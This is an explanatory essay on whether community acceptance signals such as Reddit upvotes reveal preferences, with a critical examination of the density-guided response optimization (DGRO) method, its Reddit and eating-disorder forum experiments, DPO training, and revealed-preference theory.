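# Does what a community accepts show what it prefers? The acceptance-preference correspondence and its revealed-preference critics

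## What acceptance and preference mean, and the claim that links them

Members of online communities vote on one another's posts, reply to them, repost them or ignore them, and moderators remove some of them. The acceptance-preference correspondence is the assumption that a community is more likely to prefer the responses it repeatedly accepts in these ways. Gerard and Volkova (2026) named this assumption in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*. They train language models to write as members of a given community would, and use acceptance as a stand-in for preferences that nobody has asked those members to state. The inference is much older than the name. Economists infer tastes from purchases, and search engine designers infer relevance from clicks. *Knowledge fixation and accretion* (2014), a study of the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, used an asker's acceptance of an answer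 as "a proxy for user satisfaction".

A thread from r/AskCulinary, a cooking forum on Reddit, illustrates the problem. In November 2021, somebody asked for the best way to take raspberries apart, down to the individual seeds. Tweezers were too slow, and about ten pounds of fruit had to be ready by the end of the weekend. One commenter suggested Pectinex, an enzyme product that frees citrus segments from their membranes, and wondered whether a shorter soak might loosen raspberry seeds too. Another ignored the question, explained that raspberry stains start out bright and fade to almost nothing within weeks, and hoped somebody would get nice photographs of the stained dress before then. The enzyme reply had a score of 340 and the dress reply 166 in the copy of the thread on DagsHub, a site that hosts datasets.

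The thread is the worked example for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for which researchers at Stanford collected 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments and labelled one comment in each pair as the one that users collectively prefer. In this pair, they labelled the enzyme reply as preferred. A Reddit score is one plus the upvotes minus the downvotes, so at least 339 people upvoted the enzyme reply and at least 165 upvoted the dress reply. The enzyme reply was posted two seconds after the other, so a head start can't explain its lead. But nobody asked the voters to compare the two replies, and the scores don't show whether they found the advice useful, thought it clever, or followed the votes already on display. The higher score also doesn't show that the enzyme works on raspberries, which even the person who suggested it did not know.

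### Four kinds of acceptance

"Acceptance" can mean at least four things in such a thread.

- Toleration: the community lets a response stand. The remark about the dress answered nothing, and it stayed up anyway.
- Engagement: members reply to a response, repost it or spend time on it. A cook who writes back that the enzyme will turn the berries to mush engages with the enzyme reply just as much as a cook who asks where to buy some.
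- Approval by vote: members mark a response as good. At least 165 people did this for the dress reply.
- The asker's choice: the person with the problem picks an answer. The owner of the ten pounds of raspberries orders Pectinex and ignores everything else.

An acceptance signal is a recorded trace of any of these, such as an upvote, a repost or survival of moderation.

Askers and voters on Stack Overflow disagree often enough for the difference to matter. An asker can accept one answer, while members at large vote on all of them. Ellmann and Schnecke (2018), in *Two Perspectives on Software Documentation Quality in Stack Overflow*, examined the site's data as of May 2014 and found that 18.45% of accepted answers with at least one competitor did not have the highest score. Askers were content with somewhat shorter answers than voters were. In a close reading of 20 accepted answers, Ellmann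 and Schnecke found that askers often chose answers with a code example, while voters valued background information, such as outside links. They attribute this to askers wanting enough to get on with their work and voters thinking of future use. The site displayed the accepted answer first in those years, which may have brought it extra votes, so the disagreement could well have been larger if neither judgment had influenced the other. Stack Overflow has since stopped pinning the accepted answer to the top and now sorts answers by votes by default.

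Gerard and Volkova combine several signals of acceptance: replies and retweets on Twitter, upvotes and comment depth on Reddit, replies and continued threads on specialised forums, and likes and reposts on the Russian platform VKontakte. They define acceptance as an aggregate that builds up over time, not as a property of a single message. They therefore measure acceptance density. A program converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The density at a point reflects how many accepted responses from similar contexts lie nearby. A reply that nobody has read yet can have a high acceptance density if it resembles what the community accepted before.

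### Four kinds of preference

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, to prefer A to B is to rank A as better than B within a specified set of alternatives, and nobody can strictly prefer A to B and B to A at once. An upvote is closer to calling a reply good than to ranking it above another, since a member can upvote both replies, or upvote the only one she read. When 339 people upvote one reply and 165 upvote another, the ordering comes from counting the votes, and possibly none of the voters compared the two. Scores also order every pair of replies in a thread, apart from ties, whereas a person's preferences can have gaps. In the Encyclopedia's example, a person choosing among five objects knows which one she wants and so doesn't need to rank the other four.

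A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer constructs or infers from choices. The asker who puts down the tweezers and orders Pectinex reveals a preference for the enzyme. A stated preference is the ranking people give when asked, as when a moderator polls the forum and most members say that they come for practical advice and could do without the remarks about dresses. A considered preference is what a person would prefer after adequate information and reflection. Someone who upvoted the enzyme reply might go back to recommending tweezers if it turned out that the enzyme dissolves the whole fruit. A normative preference is one that has a claim to be followed and doesn't only explain behaviour. In the raspberry thread, it is the ranking that ought to decide which reply the next person with a crate of berries sees first.

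In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two sometimes coincide. A ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a preference that ice cream parlours and governments should respect. But when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, her choice probably reflects some confusion about risk as well as what she wants. In surveys the paper cites, workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund. To tell the two cases apart, an observer needs information beyond the choices themselves, such as what each person knows and whether the choice was active or passive.

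*Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* contrasts the standard assumption that choices reveal existing preferences with the possibility that people construct their preferences as they choose. Few people come to a cooking forum with a settled view on how to take raspberries apart. A reader may form one when she sees a reply with 300 points, and her vote then records a preference that earlier votes helped produce.

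### The correspondence and its formula

In words, Gerard and Volkova's assumption is that repeated acceptance of a response makes it more likely that the response fits the community's preferences. They then write it as a formula:

$$\arg\max_r \; p(r \mid c) \;\propto\; \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}[\text{preference}(r \mid c)]$$

Here c is a community, r is a response, and p(r | c) is the acceptance density of that response in that community. 𝔼 means expected value, and "arg max" means the response that makes the expression after it largest. The sign in the middle means "is proportional to", or equal up to a constant multiplier.

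As written, the formula is not well formed. It puts a proportionality sign between two arg maxes, but each arg max is a response, not a quantity. If the enzyme reply has the highest density and the dress reply has the highest expected preference, the formula would require one reply to be a constant multiple of the other, which is meaningless for text.

One could drop the arg max on both sides, making density proportional to expected preference. That would at least make sense, but it would mean that a response with twice the density has twice the expected preference, and Gerard and Volkova offer no scale for checking this. Or one could keep the arg max and write an equals sign, so that the densest response is the most preferred. That claim is definite but doesn't suit the purpose. A single exception refutes it, and it doesn't rank the responses below the top, while a method that learns from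 pairs of responses has to rank all sorts of pairs.

The term "preference(r | c)" is also undefined, which leaves unclear whose preference it is and what question it answers. When Gerard and Volkova test their method on the Stanford dataset, they use Reddit votes to determine preference, counting the reply with the higher score as the preferred one. When they apply the method to Reddit forums on eating disorders, they include upvotes among the signals of acceptance. Using votes for both doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but unless something further connects votes to preference, agreement between acceptance density and votes is agreement between two measures of acceptance.

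The usable version is about pairs. Take two responses, r₁ and r₂, to the same context h (a question, say, or the conversation so far) in the same community. The response with the higher acceptance is the preferred one more often than chance:

$$P\big(r_1 \succ_c r_2 \;\big|\; a(r_1 \mid h,c) > a(r_2 \mid h,c)\big) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The curly sign means "community c prefers the former to the latter", and a is a measure of acceptance, which can be a vote count or an acceptance density, provided the choice is stated. The probability is over pairs of responses from the community's threads, excluding pairs between which the community has no preference. Gerard and Volkova check their assumption in this form by counting how often the reply with the higher acceptance density in a pair is also the one voters favoured.

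The claim is modest, since random choice would pick the preferred reply half the time and a true rate of 51% therefore satisfies the inequality. The claim can also hold on average across a community but fail for a whole class of its threads, such as those where a joke gains more acceptance than the advice.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who rely on the correspondence can mean three different things by it, and evidence for one may give little support to another.

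The weakest claim is that acceptance is evidence of preference. Someone who learns that the enzyme reply outscored the dress reply should become more confident that the community prefers the enzyme reply, but could still be wrong. The inequality above expresses this claim for pairs. If the more accepted response were preferred in no more than half of a fair sample of pairs, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

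A stronger claim is that acceptance ranks responses as preference does, so sorting a thread by acceptance gives the community's order of preference. Reversals refute this claim, and Ellmann and Schnecke's data contain many of them if one takes the asker's flag as the preference and the votes as the acceptance. The voters' favourite differed from the asker's in 18.45% of cases. The two agreed in the remaining cases, roughly four-fifths of the total, which supports the evidential claim fairly well, although the flagged answer's place at the top of the page may have increased the agreement.

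The strongest claim is that a community's preference is simply what it accepts, so r/AskCulinary has no preferences beyond what it upvotes, answers and leaves standing. No data could refute this, because the claim leaves no separate preference to compare the votes with. Oddly, it implies that if a hundred automated accounts upvoted the dress reply, the community would then prefer it. It also implies that a member who said "we keep upvoting jokes, and we would rather have answers" would be contradicting herself, which she doesn't seem to be.

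Economics has its own version of this last claim. *Preferences as fairness judgments* describes a strictly behaviourist account that equates preferences with choices. On that account, an estimated preference is a regularity that helps to predict what people will choose, much as a formula in physics predicts the path of a falling leaf, and it has no normative relevance. Similarly, one may define a community's preference as whatever it accepts, but the definition gives no reason to provide the community with more of it. For decades, mainstream welfare economics nonetheless tied choices to welfare. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes a consensus, firm until behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s, that the preferences people reveal in choice either provide or define a measure of their welfare. The difference between "provide" and "define" is the same as the difference between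 the evidential claim and the constitutive one. Laibson (2010), who co-wrote *How are Preferences Revealed?*, told economists in a lecture that the equivalence of normative preferences with the preferences that describe behaviour is "a philosophical position". That seems right, since collecting more data on choices cannot establish the equivalence.

Gerard and Volkova's wording shifts between the three claims. They write that communities "already express preferences implicitly" through what they accept, which sounds close to the strongest claim. Their formula looks like an attempt at the ranking claim, at least for the top of the ranking. But they introduce it with only "more likely", which fits the evidential claim. That claim is enough for training a model on pairs, provided that the more accepted response is the preferred one often enough.

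### From a recorded signal to a preference worth following

Anyone who goes from a vote count to a conclusion about what a forum, or a model trained on it, ought to offer its readers takes three steps:

recorded signal → members' approval → the community's preference → normative preference

Each step can fail while the others hold. A recorded signal may not reflect approval, since an upvote can come from an automated account, a long string of replies can be complaints, and a post can stay up because no moderator saw it. Members' approval may not add up to the community's preference, because only some members vote. Gerard and Volkova note that the signal misses the views of marginalised members, silent readers and people who have left, although a model trained on it affects them too. And even if every member votes and the community sincerely prefers something, it may have no claim to be given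 it. Gerard and Volkova concede that their method will reproduce harmful norms and misinformation wherever a community accepts them.

This last failure can also occur in an ordinary community. On the cooking site Food52, karman (2015), in *i roasted a large batch of carrots and onions in olive oil*, asked whether the vegetables were safe to eat after twelve hours without refrigeration. The reply labeled as the best-voted answer opens with "I would eat them!" The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *If you reheat food that was forgotten on the counter overnight* puts the limit for perishable food, including cooked vegetables, at two hours, and adds that reheating may not help because some bacteria form a toxin that heat cannot destroy. The votes may have accurately recorded what Food52's members would do in their own kitchens, but karman had asked about safety. Another member, who cited official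 guidelines in favor of throwing the vegetables out, remarked that people make choices for themselves that they would not make when others are involved. On that view, even a well-informed preference about one's own dinner does not settle what to tell someone else.

Small errors add up along the chain. Suppose each of the three steps points to the right reply in 80% of pairs, and the errors are independent. The recorded signal then agrees with the normative ranking in about 61% of pairs. (This is higher than 0.8 cubed, or 51%, because two wrong steps cancel out.) The 80% is invented, and real errors are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows how three fairly reliable steps can leave the evidential claim true but not very useful. It also shows why a good result for one step doesn't establish that the whole chain is reliable. Even if the first step were always right, the signal would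 agree with the ranking in only 68% of pairs.

Gerard and Volkova do not claim every step from acceptance to normative preference. They deny that acceptance amounts to "normative endorsement or consent" and call it a descriptive signal of how norms operate in practice, one that reflects the values of the members most able or willing to take part. Endorsement also differs from consent, since a member of an eating disorder forum may think a reply excellent without having agreed to have a language model trained on it. Yet deploying a model trained this way in effect treats acceptance as normative preference, because the model gives people the responses that the inferred ranking favours. Gerard and Volkova recognise this difficulty and write that without explicit governance, the community's consent and some means of redress, their method is "an analytical instrument rather than a deployment-ready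 alignment strategy".

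## How the correspondence was tested on Reddit votes

Gerard and Volkova tested the pairwise version of their assumption on seven Reddit forums. The reply with the higher acceptance density also had the higher score in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the forum, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained language models on density alone and tried the method in communities without labelled pairs, where it worked fairly well by their measures. But density measures how typical a reply is, and the labels in the Reddit test are votes, so the results are weaker evidence about preference than they seem.

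### From old replies to a trained model

The method, density-guided response optimization (DGRO), starts with replies that a community has accepted, by whatever measure of acceptance the platform records, and then follows five steps.

1. A sentence encoder, the program that produces the embeddings, turns every past reply into a vector, and does the same for the posts that the replies answered.
2. Given a new context, such as a question about raspberries, the program finds the 150 past contexts with the nearest vectors.
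3. It scores each candidate reply by its closeness to the replies that people gave in those 150 contexts.
4. It takes two candidates and labels the one with the higher score "preferred" and the other "dispreferred".
5. A language model trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO).

The score in step 3 is a kernel density estimate. Up to a constant, it is

$$\hat p(x \mid h, c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

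where x is the candidate's vector, the x_j are the vectors of the n past replies from similar contexts h in community c, and b is a bandwidth that sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. A past reply identical to the candidate contributes 1 to the sum, and a very different one contributes almost nothing. Gerard and Volkova call this local density. For comparison, they also compute a global density, which ignores the context and uses 1,000 random replies from the whole forum.

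Step 5 needs more explanation. The older way to train a model on comparisons is to fit a second model that predicts which reply people will prefer, and then to use that model's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both stages. Their starting point is the usual aim of such training, which is to earn a high reward u without moving far from a reference model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best model for that aim has a known form:

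$$\pi^*(r \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z(h)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid h)\,\exp\left(\frac{u(h,r)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π(r | h) is the probability that a model gives reply r in context h, β sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back, and Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$u(h,r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(r \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid h)} + \beta \log Z(h)$$

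In the standard statistical model of comparisons, the chance that one reply beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The Z term is the same for both replies, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from the language model's own probabilities:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_+ \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r_- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_- \mid h)}\right)$$

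The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, r₊ is the preferred reply, and r₋ is the dispreferred one. The loss falls as the model in training, π_θ, raises the probability of r₊ relative to that of r₋, with the reference model as the baseline.

This formula doesn't depend on how r₊ was chosen as the better reply. The labels usually come from people, but DGRO takes them from the density score, so DPO trains the model towards high-density replies whether or not anybody prefers them.

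### Typical replies and best replies

To see which replies get a high density score, suppose that replies sit on a line instead of in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and that the bandwidth is 1, so a past reply at distance d contributes exp(−d²/2). Four earlier threads asked how to get seeds out of fruit. Three got replies recommending a fine sieve, at positions 0, 0.2 and −0.2, and the fourth got a reply recommending an enzyme, at position 3.

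A new reply at 0, which also recommends a sieve, has density

$$\frac{1 + 0.980 + 0.980 + 0.011}{4} \approx 0.74$$

and a new reply at 3, which recommends the enzyme, has density

$$\frac{0.011 + 0.020 + 0.006 + 1}{4} \approx 0.26$$

DGRO therefore labels the sieve as preferred. If the three sieve replies had 10 upvotes each and the enzyme reply had 300, the densities would stay the same, because the formula doesn't include votes. Votes can help decide whether a reply enters the collection, but once it is in, a reply with 300 upvotes counts as much as a reply with one. Weighting each past reply by its upvotes would reverse the order, giving about 0.10 for the sieve and 0.91 for the enzyme.

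A candidate at 1.5, halfway between the sieve and the enzyme, has a density of about 0.33, even though nobody has ever posted anything there. It scores higher than the most popular reply in the collection simply because it's closer to where replies cluster.

Density measures how closely a reply resembles what many people have posted in similar threads, which is not necessarily how much the community likes it. The two often go together, since an off-topic reply is both unusual and unhelpful. But an expert answer that nobody else could have written is unusual too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which compares how language models write with how they judge writing, cites earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both very high and very low likelihood. Likelihood under a language model differs from density among embeddings, but if a similar pattern holds here, density should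 be good at weeding out the worst replies and poor at finding the best one.

### How the Reddit pairs were made

For labels, Gerard and Volkova used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the source of the raspberry thread. The researchers at Stanford built it from 18 forums, starting with the highest-scoring posts in each and searching for similar ones. They paired two comments on the same post only if the later comment had the higher score, and they labelled that comment as preferred. An early comment tends to collect more votes just because more people see it, but a later comment that takes the lead, like the enzyme reply, had no such help. (One rule on the dataset's page has this backwards and requires the preferred comment to be "no later" than the other. The introduction to the page and the field that stores the time difference both agree on the version given here, so the rule is probably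 a slip.)

They also left out comments by moderators and by the person who asked, and kept only posts with a score of at least 10 and comments with a score of at least 2. A comment needs more upvotes than downvotes to score 2, so the dataset has no replies that voters rejected on balance. Gerard and Volkova's theory is that accepted replies cluster together while rejected ones lie scattered in sparse regions. Without rejected replies, the dataset can only test whether, among replies that voters approved of, the more typical ones drew more approval.

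Researchers at Stanford warn that the preferred reply is not necessarily more factual. They also say the label may differ from the result of independent votes, because scores are public and a high score attracts more upvotes.

### What density got right

Gerard and Volkova embedded all the replies in the training set, without information about which ones voters had favoured. They then took pairs of replies from threads outside that set and counted how often the reply with the higher density also had the higher score. As an upper reference point, they used a supervised model that Stanford researchers had trained on the vote labels.

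| Forum | Test pairs | Global density | Local density | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 395 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| r/askbaking | 1,544 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 2,563 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| r/askhistorians | 164 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/changemyview | 1,836 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/asksocialscience | 188 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 1,987 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

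In every forum, local density, which measures what is typical of similar threads, predicts votes better than chance, although it is computed without vote data. It also always beats global density, which measures what is typical of the forum as a whole, by 16 points in r/asksciencefiction but only 3 in r/askhr. Gerard and Volkova plausibly infer that a community's preferences vary with the context, and that averaging over all contexts blurs them.

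However, the best results come from forums with small test sets. The 0.72 for r/askhistorians rests on 164 pairs, while r/askculinary, the forum of the raspberry thread, has the largest test set and the worst result. Pooling all 8,677 pairs gives about 53% for global density, 61% for local density and 70% for the supervised model, which was trained on votes. Local density's improvement over guessing is thus a little over half the supervised model's.

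That model's accuracy is also limited. Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, a smaller version with 780 million parameters, averages 72.0% accuracy over the dataset's forums and a second collection of comparisons, and the version with 3 billion parameters averages 72.8%. Both were trained only on Reddit pairs in which one comment had at least twice the other's score. Even with these cleaner labels, the larger model gets more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Some of the votes probably depend on things that aren't in the text.

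The results are stable under some changes to the method. Switching to another sentence encoder changed accuracy by a point or two at most, and Gerard and Volkova report that varying the number of neighbouring contexts over a wide range made little difference.

The margins of error seem too small. For r/asksocialscience, the paper reports 0.64 ± 0.01 on 188 test pairs, but one standard error from sampling 188 pairs is about 3.5 percentage points, and more if several pairs come from the same thread. One baseline also seems to be a weak test. It finds the 150 most similar posts and predicts "the majority preference label" among them. If this is the label stored in the dataset, it records only whether the preferred comment was listed as A or B, an order that Stanford's researchers randomised. The labels of neighbouring pairs would then carry no information about which reply is preferred in the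 pair being tested, so the baseline's poor results (0.49 to 0.58) wouldn't show that density captures anything that neighbours alone miss.

There is also a mismatch between the design and the results. In describing the experiment, Gerard and Volkova say that they selected five forums: r/changemyview, r/askculinary, r/askhistorians, r/legaladvice and r/explainlikeimfive. The results cover seven. Two of the five, r/legaladvice and r/explainlikeimfive, are missing, and four others have appeared. The missing ones would have been useful, since each has over 1,000 test pairs and the smaller supervised model gets 80% and 73% on them. The change may be innocent, but readers can't tell whether the choice of forums came before or after the results. (The text also gives the range of accuracies as 58% to 72%, while the lowest figure in the table is 57%.)

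### Votes checked against votes

The labels that Gerard and Volkova describe as human preferences are votes. The experiment therefore links what a community's members write to what they upvote. It doesn't link either to what members would choose if asked to compare both replies.

The density score used no votes and could have failed to predict them, so it would be too harsh to call the test circular. The collection of past replies contained both the winner and the loser of every training pair, so the score had no built-in bias toward the kind of reply that wins, yet it still identified the winner more often than chance. That is a real discovery about Reddit. It also has some value for the evidential claim about acceptance, because if typicality and votes had been unrelated, it would be hard to maintain that both reflect a common preference.

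But because the collection was mixed, not limited to highly upvoted replies, density measured resemblance to replies in general rather than to past favourites. One can therefore describe the result without mentioning preference, by saying that replies in these forums get more upvotes when they resemble many others in similar threads.

Typical replies may get more votes because members prefer them. Or they may get more votes because they stay on topic, which would explain why they beat the stray remark about a stained dress but would explain little about the choice between two serious answers. Typical replies may also share some simple feature that attracts votes, such as length. None of the baselines ranks replies by length, which would have been easy to check.

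Gerard and Volkova answer this sort of objection by comparing pairs with different strengths of agreement, measured by the ratio of the two scores. Density was more accurate where one reply had won by more, and the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.48 across all forums. They argue that accuracy would not rise with agreement if density merely favoured certain replies regardless of context.

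Any rule with some real connection to votes will predict close pairs less accurately than lopsided ones, because close votes are noisy. Suppose a rule picks the reply voters would favour in the long run 70% of the time, in close and lopsided pairs alike. If chance reverses the recorded winner in 40% of close pairs and 5% of lopsided ones, the rule is right about 54% of the close pairs and 68% of the lopsided ones. A rule that always chose the longer reply would show the same pattern, provided that voters tended to like longer replies. On the dataset's page, Stanford's researchers recommend reporting accuracy at each score ratio because strong preferences are easier to predict. A wide margin also doesn't always mean strong agreement, since early upvotes can bring in later ones.

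The correlations vary a lot between forums, from 0.90 in r/asksciencefiction to 0.81 in r/askhr and 0.75 in both r/askbaking and r/askculinary. In the other three forums they range from 0.26 to 0.60 and could be due to chance. Gerard and Volkova write in one place that five of the seven correlations are statistically significant, but by their own p-values only four are. They attribute the weaker correlations to small test sets. That is a fair explanation for r/askhistorians and r/asksocialscience, but not for r/changemyview, which has 1,836 pairs.

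### Training a model on density

In the next experiment, Gerard and Volkova used DPO to train one copy of Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on pairs labelled by density and a second copy on pairs labelled by votes. They then checked how often, in held-out pairs, each copy gave the vote-winning reply a higher average probability per word fragment than the losing reply. Averaging matters because a long text nearly always has a lower total probability than a short one.

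They report that the model trained on density recovered "a substantial fraction" of the accuracy of the model trained on votes in every forum they tried. The result doesn't depend on one particular model, since four others, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, came within 0.6 percentage points of Pythia.

The choice of scale makes the result hard to judge. The paper reports the density-trained model's accuracy as a percentage of the vote-trained model's accuracy. If the vote-trained model were right in 65% of pairs, coin flips would reach 77% of its accuracy. The same problem affects the claim that density needs little data. The number of training pairs needed to reach 95% of peak accuracy is as low as 50, in r/askhr. But in r/askculinary, where peak accuracy is 57%, coin flips already reach 88% of the peak.

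This experiment adds little to the previous one as evidence for the correspondence, because the training labels still come from typicality and the test labels from votes. It does show that DPO can pass on a noisy signal to a language model, which is useful to anyone building such a model.

### Trials where nobody had labelled anything

Gerard and Volkova developed the method for communities without labelled comparisons. Asking people in an eating disorder forum to rate replies could distress them, and outside annotators may not understand what members find helpful. Gerard and Volkova tried the method on eating disorder support communities, using about 9.2 million posts from Reddit, 1.6 million from specialised forums and 43,000 from Twitter. Clinicians and other experts helped prepare this data. They also tried the method on 8.34 million posts from VKontakte communities that document armed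 conflict.

Each comparison was between DGRO and one of three alternatives, which were an off-the-shelf model, a model that saw example posts from the community in its prompt, and a model trained to imitate the community's text (supervised fine-tuning). Three small commercial models (GPT-5-nano, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash) judged each comparison three times in random order for relevance (whether a reply suited the prompt and the community's norms) and authenticity (whether it matched the community's usual tone and style). The table gives the percentage of comparisons that DGRO won.

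| Community | Against the off-the-shelf model | Against examples in the prompt | Against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4 | 65.8 | 53.8 |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1 | 66.3 | 56.9 |
| Conflict documentation, VKontakte | 80.7 | 59.9 | 55.3 |

The comparison with fine-tuning, in the last column, matters most because fine-tuning uses the same community text without density scores. DGRO's advantage in that comparison is small. For the Reddit community it's also uncertain, because Gerard and Volkova give 53.8% in their table and 58.8% in the text. They report in the text that the result would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, which fits 58.8% but not 53.8%. After subtracting the table's margin of 3.1 points, the lower figure is only just above 50%.

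Some of the DGRO model's sample outputs do look better than the fine-tuned model's. When a Reddit community member wrote about being close to a binge, the fine-tuned model kept repeating that it was sorry. The DGRO model acknowledged that such moments are hard and suggested pausing to work out what they needed. A reader could prefer the second reply without caring about typicality.

The judging is a flawed test of preference because authenticity, as defined here, is close to typicality. A method that trains a model to produce typical replies should win when judges look for the community's usual tone, even if members are tired of that tone.

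The judges may also favour typical text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes an earlier finding that model judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. To check their judges, Gerard and Volkova had three experts per community assess 200 examples in all, and the judges matched the experts' majority in 78.4% of cases. Agreement among the experts was moderate (0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so Gerard and Volkova conclude that the judges are about as reliable as one more human. But people may share the bias towards typical text, in which case the experts' agreement with the judges can't rule it out. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) recounts a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that annotators tend to favour text to which language models assign a higher probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers.

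The experts' task also differed from the one used to produce the win rates in the table. The experts compared a model's reply with a real member's reply, whereas the win rates come from comparing two models' replies, with the real reply available as background. A judge that can tell a generated reply from a real one may not be as good at choosing between two generated replies.

Gerard and Volkova acknowledge one way the method fails. In an eating disorder community, somebody wrote that compounding pharmacies were selling semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, because of a shortage, and that this was not necessarily unsafe. A member who had taken the Hippocratic Oath answered that nobody could guarantee the safety of the compounded drug. During training, the program compared two generated replies to the same post. In one, a supposed pharmacist asked whether the shortage was real. The other explained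 that keto is a low-carb diet. The keto reply ranked higher by density, so DPO trained the model towards it.

Neither reply was good, and the researchers explain that both were too far from anything the community had accepted for a density comparison to be useful. The method always picks a winner, even when the scores are little more than noise. The researchers recommend it only for stable communities with settled norms and enough posts, and say that small, polarised or fast-changing communities still need explicit human supervision. They also warn that anyone who can coordinate votes or engagement can distort what the model learns.

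### Learning from votes, or from text alone

*ComPO* (2025) helps to separate votes from typicality by training a model directly on votes. Kumar, Park and colleagues collected over a million pairs of comments from 187 Reddit forums, using the Stanford researchers' rule that the later comment must have the higher score, and kept only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score. Then they put the forum's name in front of each question and trained the model by DPO. This method counts an unusual reply with 300 upvotes as preferred, so it would choose the enzyme reply over the sieve reply.

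GPT-4, acting as judge, favoured the model given the forum's name over one trained without it in 55% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the topic. When Kumar and colleagues gave the model the name of a random other forum, it lost to the correctly labelled version on every topic. Human annotators favoured the model with the name in 46.5% of cases and the one without it in 37.1%, and the rest were ties. In r/Conservative, the figures were 50.6% and 27.6%.

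GPT-4 and the annotators both had to predict which reply would get more upvotes in the forum, and only 58% of the annotators used the forum even occasionally. So this experiment, too, checks votes against predictions of votes. It does add evidence that votes follow local standards, at least to some extent. The effect may be small. When Kumar and colleagues trained separate models to predict which comment had won, giving them the forum's name raised accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points. They also acknowledge that adding up votes treats all members of a forum as having the same preferences.

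*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses text that people have written, rather than votes, to build its training data. Its method, PUGC, takes a text such as a web page or a book review and has a language model invent a question that the text would answer. The model then writes several answers, and a second model scores them with the original text as a reference. The best and worst answers become a training pair for DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with 60,000 texts beat GPT-4 Turbo in 35.93% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, after a correction for length. The same model trained on an existing collection of prompts won 26.56%.

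The model may have improved because of the invented questions and the facts in the reference texts, rather than the preferences that Tan and colleagues say writers express implicitly in their texts. In their own variations on the experiment, the model still reached 31.12% without the reference text, so about half of the improvement came from the invented questions. With a random text as the reference, it fell to 16.74%, slightly below where it had started. The reference therefore has to be about the question, but a relevant text could help simply because it contains the facts needed to mark an answer. The quality of the texts made little difference, which would be odd if the method depended on what good writers prefer.

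Even if PUGC picks up preferences, they belong to the person who wrote the text. A book review shows what one reader chose to say about a book, and the method doesn't record whether anyone else agreed with her.

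## What revealed-preference theory requires, and why a community is not one chooser

Gerard and Volkova write that their assumption "parallels foundational results in revealed preference theory", and that noisy individual behaviour can add up to stable community preferences. Revealed preference theory gives exact conditions under which choices fit a ranking, but its founding results are about one chooser who picks from known options and gives up the rest. Forum votes don't fully meet any of these conditions, and even if every member had a consistent ranking, the forum as a whole might not have one.

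### Consistent choices without utility

Economists in the 1930s explained purchases by the utility people expected from goods, but nobody could observe that utility. In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. He wanted to define preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. He complained that economists' only reason to believe their assumptions about tastes was that these led to plausible patterns of demand, which made the argument circular.

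Most economists didn't follow Samuelson in getting rid of mental states, and he may have changed his mind later. In *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, Hands (2014) describes revealed preference as a broad programme of several quite different theories. The consistency tests it produced are useful whatever one thinks preferences are.

The basic test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Call the set of options open to a chooser a menu. If someone chooses X from a menu that also contains Y, she must not choose Y and reject X from any other menu that contains both.

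In the Encyclopedia's example of a violation, Erna is a dinner guest offered a fruit basket. It holds one last apple, and out of politeness she takes nothing. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. She could choose the apple or nothing in both cases, so no single ranking of the two fits both choices. Her choices make sense because taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two, but an observer who records only "apple" and "nothing" will find her inconsistent.

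If a person's choices from every possible menu satisfy the weak axiom, they reveal a complete and transitive ranking that accounts for all of them. Transitive means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Schenone (2023) points out that when the axiom fails, either the ranking is defective or it doesn't account for the choices, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

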